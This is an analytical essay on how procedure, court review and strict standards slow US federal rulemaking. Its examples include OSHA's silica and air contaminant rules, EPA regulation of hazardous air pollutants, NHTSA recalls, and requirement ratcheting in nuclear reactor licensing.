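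The agency's answers go into the statement that accompanies the final rule, which is no longer concise. A federal appeals court warned agencies in 1968 not to take the word "concise" literally. Yackee and Yackee found that the National Park Service's final rules averaged 849 words between 1950 and 1975 and 4,014 words between 1976 and 1990. In 1959 the Park Service addressed public comments on a rule for two Utah parks by saying only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented". In 1986, for a rule on signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House, it wrote nearly 6,000 words in reply to comments and another 6,000 on the rule's history and justification. Some of the extra work was useful, since readers of the 1959 rule could not tell whether anyone had objected.

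According to GAO, a major rule then normally can't take effect for 60 days, which gives Congress time to reject it. Opponents can also sue. The law professor Nicholas Bagley reports in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) that about one in three challenges to agency action succeeds on some ground. If a challenge to a rule succeeds, the agency must repair the rule or drop it.

### Hard look review

Critics of ossification mostly blame the courts, especially a doctrine called hard look review. In 1970, Judge Harold Leventhal of the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to agency rules, wrote that an agency must take a "hard look" at the issues before it decides. The phrase soon came to mean the court's own review of whether the agency had done so. Judges began to demand detailed explanations, good reasons for any change of policy, and evidence that the agency had considered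 alternatives.

Some judges went further and required oral hearings on important disputed facts, which the 1946 Act does not require in ordinary rulemaking. The Supreme Court stopped this in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), a case about a rule on the environmental effects of nuclear waste. It held that courts may not force agencies to offer the public more procedure than the Act requires, though agencies may choose to do so.

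*Vermont Yankee* left judges free to examine an agency's reasons. In 1981, the law professor Paul Verkuil argued that this had much the same effect as letting them order extra procedures. A court that can't order a hearing can still make an agency do months of additional work by striking down a rule for being poorly explained. Verkuil hoped for a second *Vermont Yankee* that would stop courts from demanding fuller explanations. Pierce recalls that many scholars were dismayed when the Court instead appeared to endorse hard look review two years later.

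That case, *State Farm* (1983), concerned the repeal of a Department of Transportation rule that required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. Under Reagan, the auto safety agency cancelled the rule because most manufacturers planned to use belts that passengers could easily detach, and it doubted that these would save many lives. The Court found the cancellation arbitrary, partly because the agency had not explained why it did not simply require airbags. Under the Court's test, a rule is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise.

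The ground that an agency ignored an important aspect of the problem probably adds the most work. A judge who uses it only has to find that the analysis is incomplete, not decide whether the rule is good. Almost any analysis is incomplete somewhere, and officials can't tell beforehand which gap a judge will notice, so they try to fill all of them. McGarity adds that an agency may never finish a rule that a court sends back, because staff move to other projects and priorities change.

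Estimates differ on how often courts send challenged rules back to agencies. Pierce has estimated 50% or more. Judge Patricia Wald, who sat on the federal appeals court in Washington, put the figure at 22% of challenged decisions and thought that many of those needed only a better explanation. *Ossification Revisited* (Jordan, 2000) concludes that court review hampers agencies less than critics claim, though it may discourage them from attempting complex rules. Even Wald's lower figure could discourage an agency that has to work on a rule for years before learning whether it will survive review.

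### From rules to recalls

The most famous example of an agency whose rulemaking was hindered by court review is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the agency in *State Farm*. Congress created the federal auto safety programme in 1966 to write standards for new cars. *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, a 1990 history by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, describes how the agency largely gave up writing standards from the mid-1970s and turned to recalling defective vehicles.

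Its record in court helps to explain why. Mashaw and Harfst counted twelve cases about the agency's rules, and the agency lost six of them. It lost only one case about a recall. The agency had to show that a particular model had a safety defect to defend a recall, but to defend a rule it had to justify a prediction about how millions of future cars and drivers would behave, against manufacturers who knew more about cars than it did.

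Recalls are a poor substitute for rules because they come after the cars are on the road and mostly correct faults in a design instead of making manufacturers adopt a safer one. An agency limited to recalls could make a company replace faulty seat belts, but it would struggle to get airbags into cars that never had them. In 2013 McGarity reported that the agency still wrote few rules unless a statute required them. Congress had ordered the rear-camera rule, for example.

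Pierce contrasts this with the federal board that Congress set up in 1852 to stop steamboat boilers exploding. The board had to give reasons for its actions, but it didn't have to follow any other procedures, and no court could review its work. Within five years, explosions had fallen by 80%. The auto safety agency took almost twenty years to issue a rule on a single well-known hazard. The comparison favors the board, which dealt with one machine and one obvious way for it to fail. Still, the board would probably have moved more slowly if every boiler owner could have taken it to court.

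### Workplace standards and silica

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no easy substitute for rules when a hazard is widespread and legal. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that the standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, with a range of 15 months to 19 years.

Officials and outside experts told GAO that OSHA's rulemaking was slow because of growing procedural requirements, strict court review and shifting priorities. OSHA is partly responsible for the shifting priorities, since moving staff to one standard left others waiting. Each standard is also expensive to produce, which limits how many OSHA can work on at once. OSHA follows heavier procedures than other agencies because it believes its statute requires more formal proceedings than ordinary rulemaking.

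OSHA can issue an emergency standard without going through the usual rulemaking process, but it must meet a demanding legal test. When GAO reported, OSHA had not issued one since 1983. It later issued two during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Supreme Court blocked the larger one. At the time of the report, OSHA dealt with urgent hazards mostly through education and employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised dangers. For example, it published information about diacetyl, a butter flavouring that doctors had linked to lung disease in popcorn factory workers.

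GAO also compared OSHA with two other regulators. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review certain air standards regularly, and EPA officials said this had helped them keep setting standards. OSHA's statute contains no such requirement. Mine safety officials said they benefited from inspectors who visit every mine at least twice a year and from a research group devoted to mining, whereas OSHA has to gather much of its information through slow site visits. These differences suggest that OSHA is slowed by a lack of information and of any duty to update old rules, as well as by procedure.

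The silica rule shows how delay can lead to deaths. Workers breathe in silica dust when they cut or grind stone, brick and concrete, and it can scar their lungs and kill them. OSHA sent a draft rule to the White House in February 2011, and it stayed there for two and a half years despite the 90-day limit. OSHA proposed the rule in August 2013 and estimated that it would save nearly 700 lives and prevent 1,600 new cases of silicosis a year. In November 2013, McGarity predicted that the rule would take years more, and OSHA issued it in March 2016. If OSHA's estimate was right, each year of delay would eventually lead to about 700 deaths that the rule would have prevented.

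### Testing the thesis at the Interior Department

Critics choose to write about OSHA and the auto safety agency, so these agencies may not be typical. Yackee and Yackee, a lawyer and a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin, tested whether rulemaking in general had ossified. They needed an agency that had existed before the courts and presidents added their demands, which ruled out OSHA and the EPA, both founded in 1970. They chose the Department of the Interior, whose responsibilities include public land, national parks and endangered species.

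They collected every proposal that the department put out for comment between 1950 and 1990 and matched the proposals to their final rules, which gave them 2,718 final rules. Since McGarity dated the trouble to the mid-1970s, they compared the rules proposed up to 1975 with those proposed later. If he was right, the department should have issued fewer rules after 1975, abandoned more proposals, taken longer to finish the rest, and relied more on informal policy statements.

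| | Proposed 1950–1975 | Proposed 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Final rules finished within about 200 days of proposal | 80% | 40% |
| Final rules finished within a year of proposal | 90% | 65% |

Only the prediction about delay came true. Excluding the early 1950s, when it rarely invited comments, the department issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period. It abandoned proposals about as often as before. It did not issue more press releases, orders or rules without public comment, although these are rough measures of informal policymaking. Rules took longer, but most still became final within a year of proposal. McGarity had complained that an average rule could now take five years, but only 17 of the department's rules, under 1%, took that long.

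An earlier study by Yackee and Yackee, covering rules from across the federal government from the 1980s to 2006, also found little evidence of ossification. Rules subject to extra requirements from Congress or the president tended to move faster, perhaps because agencies gave them priority. In 2002, Stuart Shapiro had found little sign of ossification in state governments.

### Which rules, and when to start the clock

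Pierce replied in the same issue of the law review that the study had tested the wrong claim, because the ossification thesis concerns the hundred or so rules a year that involve large sums and powerful opponents, not the thousands of uncontroversial ones. He admitted that its supporters, including himself, had often described it too broadly.

The Interior data give this some support. Even after 1975, the department's Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year, but only slightly under 60% of its rules on endangered species. Those rules can stop a landowner from building or a company from logging. They also depend on difficult biology, so politics may not be the only reason for the delay. But Pierce's version would predict that these rules would be the slow ones.

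Pierce's other main objection was that Yackee and Yackee measured from the published proposal, when much of the work is already over. Wendy Wagner and two colleagues had traced 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution from the beginning and found that they took about four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. The silica rule, for example, took about two and a half years from proposal but five from the day OSHA sent the draft to the White House, and OSHA had been working on it for years before that.

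Yackee and Yackee had acknowledged this weakness. Pierce then applied the EPA's ratio to the Interior Department and suggested that most of its rules had really taken six to eight years. That contradicts his first objection. If everyday rules are not ossified, he should not assume that a rule about signs in a park needed as much preparation as a limit on toxic emissions. It is also not clear that the study picked the wrong dates. Pierce argued that courts had begun to burden agencies well before 1975 and that the Supreme Court had reduced this burden in the 1970s, but Yackee and Yackee took their dates from McGarity.

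Bagley points out that the number of rules is a poor measure of their strength, since an agency that fears litigation may issue several weak rules instead of one strict one. The number might also have grown faster under a simpler procedure, as technology created more to regulate. Neither side can count the rules that officials wanted to write but never proposed, because they don't appear in the records.

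For a standard of how long is too long, Pierce proposed the deadlines that Congress sets. One study found that the EPA had met only 17% of 328 deadlines for rules under the Clean Air Act. That is a poor record, but some deadlines are unrealistic from the start, and missing one doesn't show that procedure was to blame. Deadlines can also pull staff away from other rules. (The NRC's rule changes of 2026 followed a presidential order that set deadlines of this kind.)

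By 2013 McGarity had narrowed the claim further, conceding that the process works well enough for minor rules and "reasonably well for many rules designated 'major'", and confining the argument to rules that companies will spend heavily to defeat. This narrower thesis is believable but hard to test, because such rules are technically difficult and have powerful opponents, so they would be slow under any procedure. To measure how much delay the procedure causes, a researcher would need to compare similar high-stakes rules under lighter and heavier requirements, and Pierce accepted that nobody had systematically studied even how long such rules take on average. The evidence from OSHA and the EPA shows that some important rules take most of a decade, but not how many years a simpler procedure would save.

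### Is some ossification useful?

Nielson argues that delay can itself be valuable, because rules that are hard to change are easier to rely on. Most others in this dispute treat delay as a drawback, even if they think the procedures are worth the delay.

An agency that can't easily break its promises can offer a company less in return for the same investment. Suppose the agency wants a company to build a cleaner plant that costs $10 million and will run for ten years, and in return offers relief from other requirements worth a fixed sum each year. If the relief were certain to last, $1 million a year would cover the cost, ignoring interest. But a new administration might withdraw it. If procedure makes repeal so slow that the relief has a 98% chance of surviving each year, the company can expect about nine years' worth, and the agency must offer about $1.1 million a year. If officials can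 change their minds easily and the chance is 85%, the company can expect only about four and a half years' worth, and the agency must offer about $2.2 million a year.

Nielson also thinks delay helps the public accept a rule. Most people don't follow regulation closely, so they need time to find out what an agency is planning and to support or fight it. This matters most for the biggest rules, which are also the most likely to be slow.

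Nielson concedes that stability helps when an agency wants companies to invest, but less so when it simply wants a practice to stop. He also concedes that an agency may commit too firmly and get stuck with a scheme that doesn't work. He accepts that nobody yet has the data to say how much delay is best, and recommends experiments.

Another limit of the argument about investment is that it supports slow repeal but not slow adoption. Workers exposed to the solvent gain nothing from a commitment that the agency has not yet made. A legislature could make rules quick to adopt and slow to remove, to keep the benefit without the delay, but this would likely create a regulatory ratchet. Using the same procedure for both at least avoids building a ratchet into the law.

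Bagley argues that each procedural requirement looks reasonable alone, but together they can stop an agency from acting. Agencies have few managers, who oversee many projects at once, so even a small extra task may wait for weeks. The delay gives opponents time to lobby, raise money or wait for the next election. Congressional Republicans who want less regulation evidently expect more procedure to help them, since Bagley notes that they have repeatedly proposed it, including hearings with cross-examination for the most important rules.

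Bagley thinks lawyers' two usual defenses of these procedures are exaggerated: that they are the source of agencies' legitimacy, and that they protect against capture, meaning control of an agency by the industry it regulates. People also judge a government by whether it solves their problems, and an agency that takes nineteen years to protect workers is unlikely to earn their trust. As for capture, well-funded companies are best placed to use a long procedure, because they can pay for lawyers and consultants at every stage. Bagley would keep some procedure and points out that Congress and the president can restrain agencies without it.

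Yackee and Yackee's evidence on the Park Service is a partial answer. The public learned far more from a rule in 1986 than in 1959, and writing those 12,000 words took work. But this doesn't show that each later addition has been worth the burden it created, and Bagley is right that reformers seldom ask whether it has.

### Repealing a rule

Bagley also argues that procedure favours people who want less regulation. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule see no ideological slant in administrative law and cite *State Farm*, in which the Court examined a repeal as closely as it would have examined a new rule. Bagley replies that a body of law built on distrust of the state will restrain the state more than it helps the state. His reply is convincing for OSHA, where no rule means no restriction, but less so for a licensing agency, where outdated rules that are hard to change can keep new technology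 off the market.

Procedure also makes existing rules harder to change. Nearly every president since Jimmy Carter has told agencies to review their old rules, but McGarity reports that officials avoid doing so because revising a rule means going through the whole process again. Officials are also wary of experimenting, since a rule that turns out badly is hard to undo.

In early 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to withdraw two old rules for every new one. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Embracing Ossification* (2018) notes that complaints about burdensome procedure had commonly come from supporters of regulation. Now the same procedure hindered deregulation, and Bagley observed liberals using administrative law to resist the administration.

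Kovacs (2018) saw a danger for everyone when court-made requirements prevent agencies from responding to elections and new circumstances, because presidents then start to make the important decisions themselves. Trump's memorandum of April 2025 fits that description. It told agencies to repeal clearly unlawful rules without first taking comments, wherever they could rely on the Administrative Procedure Act's "good cause" exception. A president would have had little reason to issue such an order if the ordinary repeal process had been quick.

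The exception covers cases where taking comments would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Before 2025, agencies seldom used it or similar shortcuts for important rules. GAO found that between January 2013 and January 2025 they issued 128 major rules, about one in nine, without first proposing them, and 55 of those were responses to COVID-19. Outside the pandemic years, the number was between two and ten a year. An agency can more easily persuade a court that it had to skip comments in a pandemic than that it had to skip them to repeal a rule that has stood for twenty years.

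Another shortcut is the direct final rule, which takes effect on a set date unless someone objects. GAO says agencies are meant to use it for routine matters and must withdraw it if they receive adverse comments. In May 2025 the Department of Energy used direct final rules to rescind a batch of its regulations. Thousands of people objected, and in July the department postponed several of the repeals to consider their comments.

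## How very strict rules can leave more hazards unregulated

OSHA has issued so few standards partly because its procedures are slow, but another reason may be that the standards it did issue were very strict. In 1981 the policy analyst John Mendeloff argued in *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* that American regulators controlled a few toxic substances too tightly and most others not at all, and that the overregulation helped cause the underregulation. He recommended issuing more standards and making each one less strict.

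Mendeloff called a standard too strict if its last increment of safety cost more than it was worth. He applied this test to five OSHA standards, using estimates by John Morrall and Ivy Broder of the cost per cancer death averted.

| Standard | Average cost per cancer death averted |
|---|---|
| Arsenic | $20.2 million |
| Benzene | $18.9 million |
| Coke-oven emissions | $4.5 million |
| Acrylonitrile | $3.5 million |
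| Asbestos | Under $200,000 |

Studies of the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs implied that preventing one accidental death was worth between $200,000 and $5 million. The arsenic and benzene rules cost far more than that for each death prevented.

The averages also understate the cost of the strictest part of each standard. OSHA cut the permitted exposure to acrylonitrile, a chemical used in plastics, from 20 parts per million to 2. The last reductions cost more than the first, and Mendeloff thought going from 3 parts per million to 2 probably cost at least $7 million per death averted. Someone who valued preventing a death at $3.5 million should therefore have set the limit above 2 parts per million.

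### How strictness uses up an agency's capacity

Until the Reagan administration, OSHA usually sought the strictest standard that a court would uphold. To defend such a standard, it needed evidence that workers were in danger even at low exposures and that industry could afford the controls. Its small staff spent years gathering this evidence and could not work on other substances in the meantime.

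Strict standards also gave companies more reason to sue. By 1981, industry had challenged every major OSHA rule except the one on acrylonitrile, which did not push companies to the limits of their technology. Unions and environmental groups would be more likely to sue over milder rules, but Mendeloff expected fewer lawsuits overall because these groups had less money for lawyers.

Political tolerance for costly regulation was also limited. Mendeloff thought that many people who would accept spending $1 billion a year to prevent 100 cancer deaths would balk at spending $100 billion to prevent 10,000, though the cost per death prevented is the same. People who expect any new standard to be too strict may also prefer no standard at all.

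OSHA's record fits this argument only in part. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *After 44 years, halting progress on workplace disease* (2015), OSHA issued standards for benzene, arsenic, lead, cotton dust, acrylonitrile and a pesticide in 1978. The two most expensive standards in the table came from that year, one of OSHA's most productive, when the agency had a determined leader and strong union support.

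OSHA's very strict benzene standard made later health standards harder to issue, including mild ones. OSHA had cut the limit from 10 parts per million to 1 without estimating how many workers the old limit endangered. Industry sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck the standard down, ruling that OSHA must show a "significant" risk at existing exposures before it sets any permanent health standard.

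### One strict standard or five milder ones

Mendeloff compared a hypothetical agency that issues one standard a year, cutting exposure by 95%, with one that issues five a year, each cutting exposure by 50%. He thought the second agency's standards would very likely cost less per death averted.

Suppose that five substances each kill 100 workers a year, and that deaths fall in proportion to exposure. The strict standard, which cuts exposure to one substance by 95%, prevents 95 deaths a year, while the five milder standards, which halve exposure to each substance, prevent 250. Suppose also that the cost of a standard is proportional to the exposure it removes divided by the exposure that remains. If halving exposure to one substance costs $10 million a year, cutting it by 95% costs 19 times as much, or $190 million. The five milder standards together cost $50 million a year, or $200,000 per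 death averted, compared with $2 million for the strict one.

The tenfold difference comes from the assumed cost curve. If every percentage point cost the same to remove, both agencies' rules would cost the same per death prevented, and the second agency would prevent more deaths only by making industry spend more. The assumption about deaths also matters, because if a substance is harmless below a certain level, halving exposure might prevent every death or none, depending on workers' initial exposure.

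The result also depends on the other four hazards being large. If the first substance kills 100 workers a year and the others kill 10 each, the strict standard prevents 95 deaths a year, while the five milder ones prevent only 70. The other four would have to kill more than 90 workers a year in total for the milder approach to save more lives. This is a serious problem for the argument, because asbestos accounted for almost 90% of the cancer deaths that the five real standards were expected to avert. If OSHA had already dealt with the worst substance, the remaining ones might have been minor.

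Mendeloff acknowledged that nobody had done the analysis needed to rule this out. He pointed out that scientists had confirmed only about twenty substances as causes of human cancer but had found several hundred that caused cancer in animals. OSHA had also not acted on more than thirty new or lower limits that its scientific advisers had recommended. By not acting, it had in effect wrongly approved any serious hazard those limits would have covered.

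Finally, the comparison assumes that an agency can issue five mild standards with the effort it needs for one strict standard. OSHA tested this assumption in 1989.

### Section 112 and vinyl chloride

A law can have the same effect as a strict standard if it leaves an agency no acceptable way to regulate. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and then limit their emissions. After listing a pollutant, the EPA had 180 days to propose limits and another 180 to make them final, and anyone could sue if it missed the deadline. The limits had to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety", and the law did not mention cost. The EPA could undo a listing only by showing that the pollutant was "clearly" not hazardous, which Graham, in *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* (1985), considered practically impossible. But the law set no deadline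 for listing a pollutant.

Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, causes a rare liver cancer. Scientists could not identify a safe dose, so the only emission limit certain to be safe was zero. The EPA feared that a zero limit would close an entire industry. It estimated that uncontrolled emissions caused between fewer than one and twenty cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living near the plants. Officials could either ignore the wording of the law or shut factories to remove a small and uncertain risk. They put off listing vinyl chloride as a hazardous air pollutant from May 1974 to December 1975. Graham attributes the delay to a wish to avoid triggering the legal deadlines for regulation that followed a listing.

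In 1976 the EPA issued a standard based on the best available technology, which it expected to cut emissions by 95%. Environmentalists sued because the law referred to health, not technology. To settle the case, the EPA proposed halving the main limit and adopting zero emissions as a goal. It then took no action on the proposal for more than seven years and withdrew it in 1985, which led to another lawsuit. In *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Bork (1987) wrote for the full federal appeals court in Washington that the law did not require a ban, but that the EPA could not rely on the best available technology alone. Seventeen years after Congress passed the law, the EPA still had to work out how strict its standards should be.

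Other pollutants went unregulated in the meantime. Because listing a pollutant had such drastic consequences, the EPA wanted overwhelming evidence first. It had named 37 priority pollutants in 1977. By June 1983 it had started health assessments for 19 of them, and its scientific advisers had approved two of the assessments in writing. By 1985 the EPA had listed eight pollutants in all and regulated five.

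Graham blames the law for the EPA's slow progress because it persisted under five administrators with different politics. Politics still mattered, since Anne Gorsuch, Reagan's first EPA administrator, listed and regulated nothing in two years. But the Carter administration, which was far more sympathetic to environmentalists, issued no final standards under section 112 either. The EPA's standards were milder than a literal reading of the law required, so the strictness that held the agency back came mostly from the statute.

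### The 428 workplace limits

OSHA took most of its exposure limits from existing standards. The law let it adopt such standards without public comment during the agency's first two years, and in 1971 it adopted about 425 limits, mostly from recommendations an association of industrial hygienists had made in 1968. Over the next seventeen years, it completed only 24 rules on individual substances. In June 1988, it proposed to catch up by updating hundreds of limits in one rule, again relying heavily on the hygienists' recommendations.

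The final rule, issued in January 1989, covered 428 substances. It lowered 212 limits, set limits for 164 substances that had none, and left the other 52 unchanged. OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths and 55,000 illnesses a year. The whole process took seven months, while OSHA normally needed about seven years to set a single standard.

Industry challenged some limits in court as too strict, and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, challenged many as too weak. In July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the entire rule. Judge Fay (1992), in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA*, accepted that OSHA could regulate many substances together, but held that it had to justify each limit separately. OSHA had to show that existing exposure posed a significant risk and that the new limit reduced that risk as far as each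 affected industry could manage.

Many of the limits had serious flaws. OSHA cited no studies for its limit on aluminium welding fumes. It judged whether dry cleaners could afford a lower limit on a solvent by comparing their costs with the income of all personal services, including barbers and funeral homes. The court also faulted some limits for being too weak. OSHA expected 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers exposed to vinyl bromide at the new limit over their working lives, but it had not claimed that a lower limit was unfeasible.

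Fay conceded that OSHA's approach might have been "the only practical way" to update the limits, but said that only Congress could authorise it. Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court should have left the unchallenged limits in force. Instead, OSHA returned to the 1971 limits in March 1993, though it said in *Air Contaminants* (1993) that many of them were out of date and did not protect workers well enough. Some states with their own programmes kept the newer limits.

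The case counts against Mendeloff's argument in one respect. Milder limits did not prevent lawsuits, and OSHA needed separate proof for every substance however lenient the limit, so five mild standards could take nearly five times the work of one. But the law required this proof partly because it required strict limits. An agency that must protect every worker as far as is feasible has to find out what is feasible in each industry, and cannot settle for a quick improvement.

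OSHA issued 11 health standards during the 1990s. The Center for Public Integrity counted only two more between 2001 and mid-2015, which brought the total to 36 in 44 years. The silica rule followed in 2016.

### Rewriting section 112

In 1990 Congress changed how the EPA regulates air pollution, but it never made a similar change for workplace hazards. Congress listed 189 pollutants itself and told the EPA to set limits for each type of source, such as refineries or steel mills. For large sources, the EPA had to start from what pollution controls could achieve and then check the remaining health risk. It no longer had to establish a safe dose before acting.

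A group of lawyers (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992) warned that the new programme might prove no more effective than the old one. They were wrong at least about the pace of regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) reports that the EPA had final standards for seven pollutants by 1990 and has since issued standards for more than 230 categories of sources. These totals are not directly comparable, because one standard for refineries can cover many pollutants, but the increase in scope is still very large.

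This supports Mendeloff's claim that a demanding legal test can keep an agency from regulating widely, but it gives less support to the idea that wider regulation has to be milder. The law requires large sources to use the "maximum achievable" control technology, and the D.C. Circuit (2015), the appeals court in Washington, says the EPA may not set a limit less strict than the resulting minimum. The technology standard for vinyl chloride had already been strict enough to cut emissions by 95%. Congress seems to have widened the programme mainly by reducing what the EPA had to prove.

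It also changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. A list from Congress was probably not enough by itself. In 1977 Congress had ordered the EPA to decide on four named pollutants within one or two years, and the EPA listed and regulated none of them in time.

### Whether weak first standards last

Mendeloff expected unions and environmentalists to reply that strict standards protect more people in the long run. An agency that sets a mild limit may never return to tighten it, so the first standard could last for decades.

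The earlier example shows when they would be right. Suppose there are only five dangerous substances, each killing 100 workers a year. The milder agency regulates them all in the first year and prevents 250 deaths a year from then on. The strict agency regulates one a year, but overtakes the milder one in the third year by preventing 285 deaths. If there are 25 such substances, the strict agency doesn't overtake the milder one until the fourteenth year. If at least five new ones appear every year, it never does. Mendeloff therefore thought the reply assumed that new hazards would eventually stop appearing, and that a life saved later counted as much as one saved now.

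The record supports the claim that first standards last. In 2013, OSHA warned employers that its limits, most of which still dated from 1971, were "not adequately protective". The EPA promised to tighten its 1976 vinyl chloride standard but never did. The 1990 law requires the EPA to review the risk that remains after its first standards, but the review doesn't have to lead to a stricter rule. When the EPA reviewed its standard for plants that make or use synthetic organic chemicals, it left the standard unchanged, and the court in Washington upheld that decision in an opinion by Judge Silberman (2008).

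A weak standard can still be better than none. After a court struck down the 1989 rule, the 212 substances with older limits went back to those limits, while the 164 newly regulated substances again had no specific limit. Strict standards can also be repealed. The EPA repealed its Mercury and Air Toxics Standards in 2026.

It is unclear how much of OSHA's low output came from strictness. Shapiro and McGarity's *Reorienting OSHA* (1989) lists many other causes. OSHA had too few scientists, and its research institute belonged to a different department. The agency had no permanent head for more than two of its first seventeen years. Companies also saved money by delaying standards.

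Mendeloff named some of these causes himself. He thought the theoretical case for regulating more hazards less strictly was strong, but admitted that there was a "much weaker empirical case" that strictness had deprived the public of substantial health benefits. His *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation* (1988) nevertheless turned the question in the article's title into a statement in its subtitle, "How Overregulation Causes Underregulation at OSHA". Later history makes that statement more believable for laws that demand near-total safety than for individual strict standards.

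## How requirements accumulated in nuclear licensing

In the 1970s, while OSHA struggled to issue a handful of exposure limits, the federal nuclear regulator added requirements so quickly that companies complained of redesigning plants they had already begun to build. The main difference was that every reactor needed a construction permit and later an operating licence. Staff reviewing an application could therefore ask for a design change without first writing a general rule, and companies usually agreed in order to get their licence.

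The industry called this accumulation of requirements "ratcheting", after the wrench that tightens a bolt but never loosens it. In December 1973 the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed reactors until the NRC took over in 1975, answered the complaint in a paper for the commissioners, *Regulatory Program for Minimizing and Controlling Ratcheting*. They distinguished backfits from "forefits", new requirements for plants still under review. *Going by the Book*, Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan's 1982 study of unreasonable regulation, later applied the image to regulation in general in a chapter called "The Regulatory Ratchet".

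The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, distinguished the ratchet from "regulatory turbulence", his term for requirements that change while a plant is being built. His 1990 book chapter *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* compared typical projects with the best ones. Labour cost about $1,520 per kilowatt at typical plants and $660 at the best, in 1987 dollars. If both groups had to meet similar standards, strict rules alone can't explain that gap, and Cohen blamed turbulence for much of it.

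### Why requirements are easier to add than to remove

Accidents and lawsuits tend to add requirements. An accident reveals a particular weakness, and people expect officials to correct it. Nothing comparable prompts anyone to delete a rule, since a plant that runs safely for ten years under a needless requirement doesn't make the news. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours lighter regulation, describes rules piling up, each a reaction to some event. Officials also have their own reason to add requirements. As *Nuclear Power Regulation*, an article on the Cato Institute's website, notes, regulators who can't give the public a convincing estimate of a reactor's risk can still point to the requirements they have imposed.

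Old requirements also survive because nobody has the job of removing them. The AEC's 1973 programme set up a committee of senior managers, all from the regulatory staff, to decide whether, when and for which plants to impose each new requirement. An applicant who disagreed could appeal to the Director of Licensing. The programme might have slowed the additions, but it included no step for reviewing requirements already in force. The staff regarded the growth as a "necessary evolution" in an industry with little more than 15 years of experience. That was a fair description of the early 1970s, but it gave them no reason to plan for some of the requirements becoming obsolete.

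A standard that requires whatever is "reasonable" can also become stricter as companies can afford more. If officials treat a safety measure as reasonable whenever a plant could pay for it and still compete, any saving elsewhere in the plant lets them add another requirement. Critics of the NRC think this happened with radiation limits.

### Calvert Cliffs and the length of reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) relied on utilities and other agencies for much of this work. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued, and in July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the AEC had to prepare its own environmental impact statement and could not confine it to radiation. The AEC chose not to appeal. That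 October its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry not to expect the agency to fight political battles on the industry's behalf.

The AEC now had to review plants that were already operating or under construction, as well as those waiting for permits. In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (2022), Andrew Benson cites an account in which reactor licensing stopped for 18 months. It can't have stopped completely, because the AEC issued at least nine construction permits in 1972. Congress helped that year by letting the AEC grant temporary operating licences without the new review.

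According to Benson, the AEC took an average of 14 months to review the construction permit applications it approved before the ruling. Applications already pending when the ruling came took 40 months, and those filed afterwards took 33.

These averages overstate the ruling's effect. An application from 1969 counts as affected by the ruling only if the AEC had not finished reviewing it by July 1971. Slow cases therefore fell into the 40-month group and quick ones into the 14-month group, so some gap would have appeared even if the court had ruled the other way. Benson also cautions that review times were already rising in the late 1960s. Economist Linda Cohen's *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979) gives the averages by year of application.

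| Year of application | Average months to a construction permit |
|---|---|
| 1966 | 13 |
| 1967 | 13 |
| 1968 | 23 |
| 1969 | 28 |
| 1970 | 38 |
| 1971 | 35 |
| 1972 | 24 |
| 1973 | 27 |

She attributed the jump between 1967 and 1968 to the Calvert Cliffs ruling, but the dates don't fit. With reviews averaging 23 months, even an application filed in December 1968 would have had its permit by the end of 1970, well before the ruling. Workload is a more likely cause of the early rise. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that the licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold in the 1960s, while the staff grew by only 50 percent. Before the boom, between 1963 and 1965, reviews took about nine months, according to *Nuclear Power Plant Regulation* (Beckjord, 1977).

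The Calvert Cliffs ruling probably added to the peak in 1970 and 1971, and the AEC then learned to handle environmental reviews faster. But the average review for operating licences rose from 21 months for those granted before the ruling to 46 months for those pending at the time, and reviews kept lengthening through the decade. Benson notes that a temporary disruption from new paperwork can't explain this.

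Whenever a reactor in Benson's data did not complete the review process, the utility had withdrawn its application. The regulators refused none. If the AEC and NRC wrongly blocked safe reactors, they did it by delaying reviews and adding requirements until the utility gave up.

### Guides and backfits

In November 1970 the AEC began publishing regulatory guides, in which its staff explained how an applicant could satisfy the regulations. The guides were not binding, but following them improved the chances of a quick approval. In 1973 the staff issued 36 new guides on plant design and construction. Annual revisions peaked at 30 in 1978.

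Benson warns that many of the early guides may have explained requirements that already existed, so the numbers could exaggerate the change. Guides did not only accumulate, since the staff withdrew batches of them in 1981, 1991 and 2010. But the NRC may withdraw a guide because a binding regulation or an industry code now covers the same subject, in which case the requirement remains. Benson did not count changes to the regulations themselves. There is therefore good evidence that the staff added requirements quickly, but little evidence of how many they removed.

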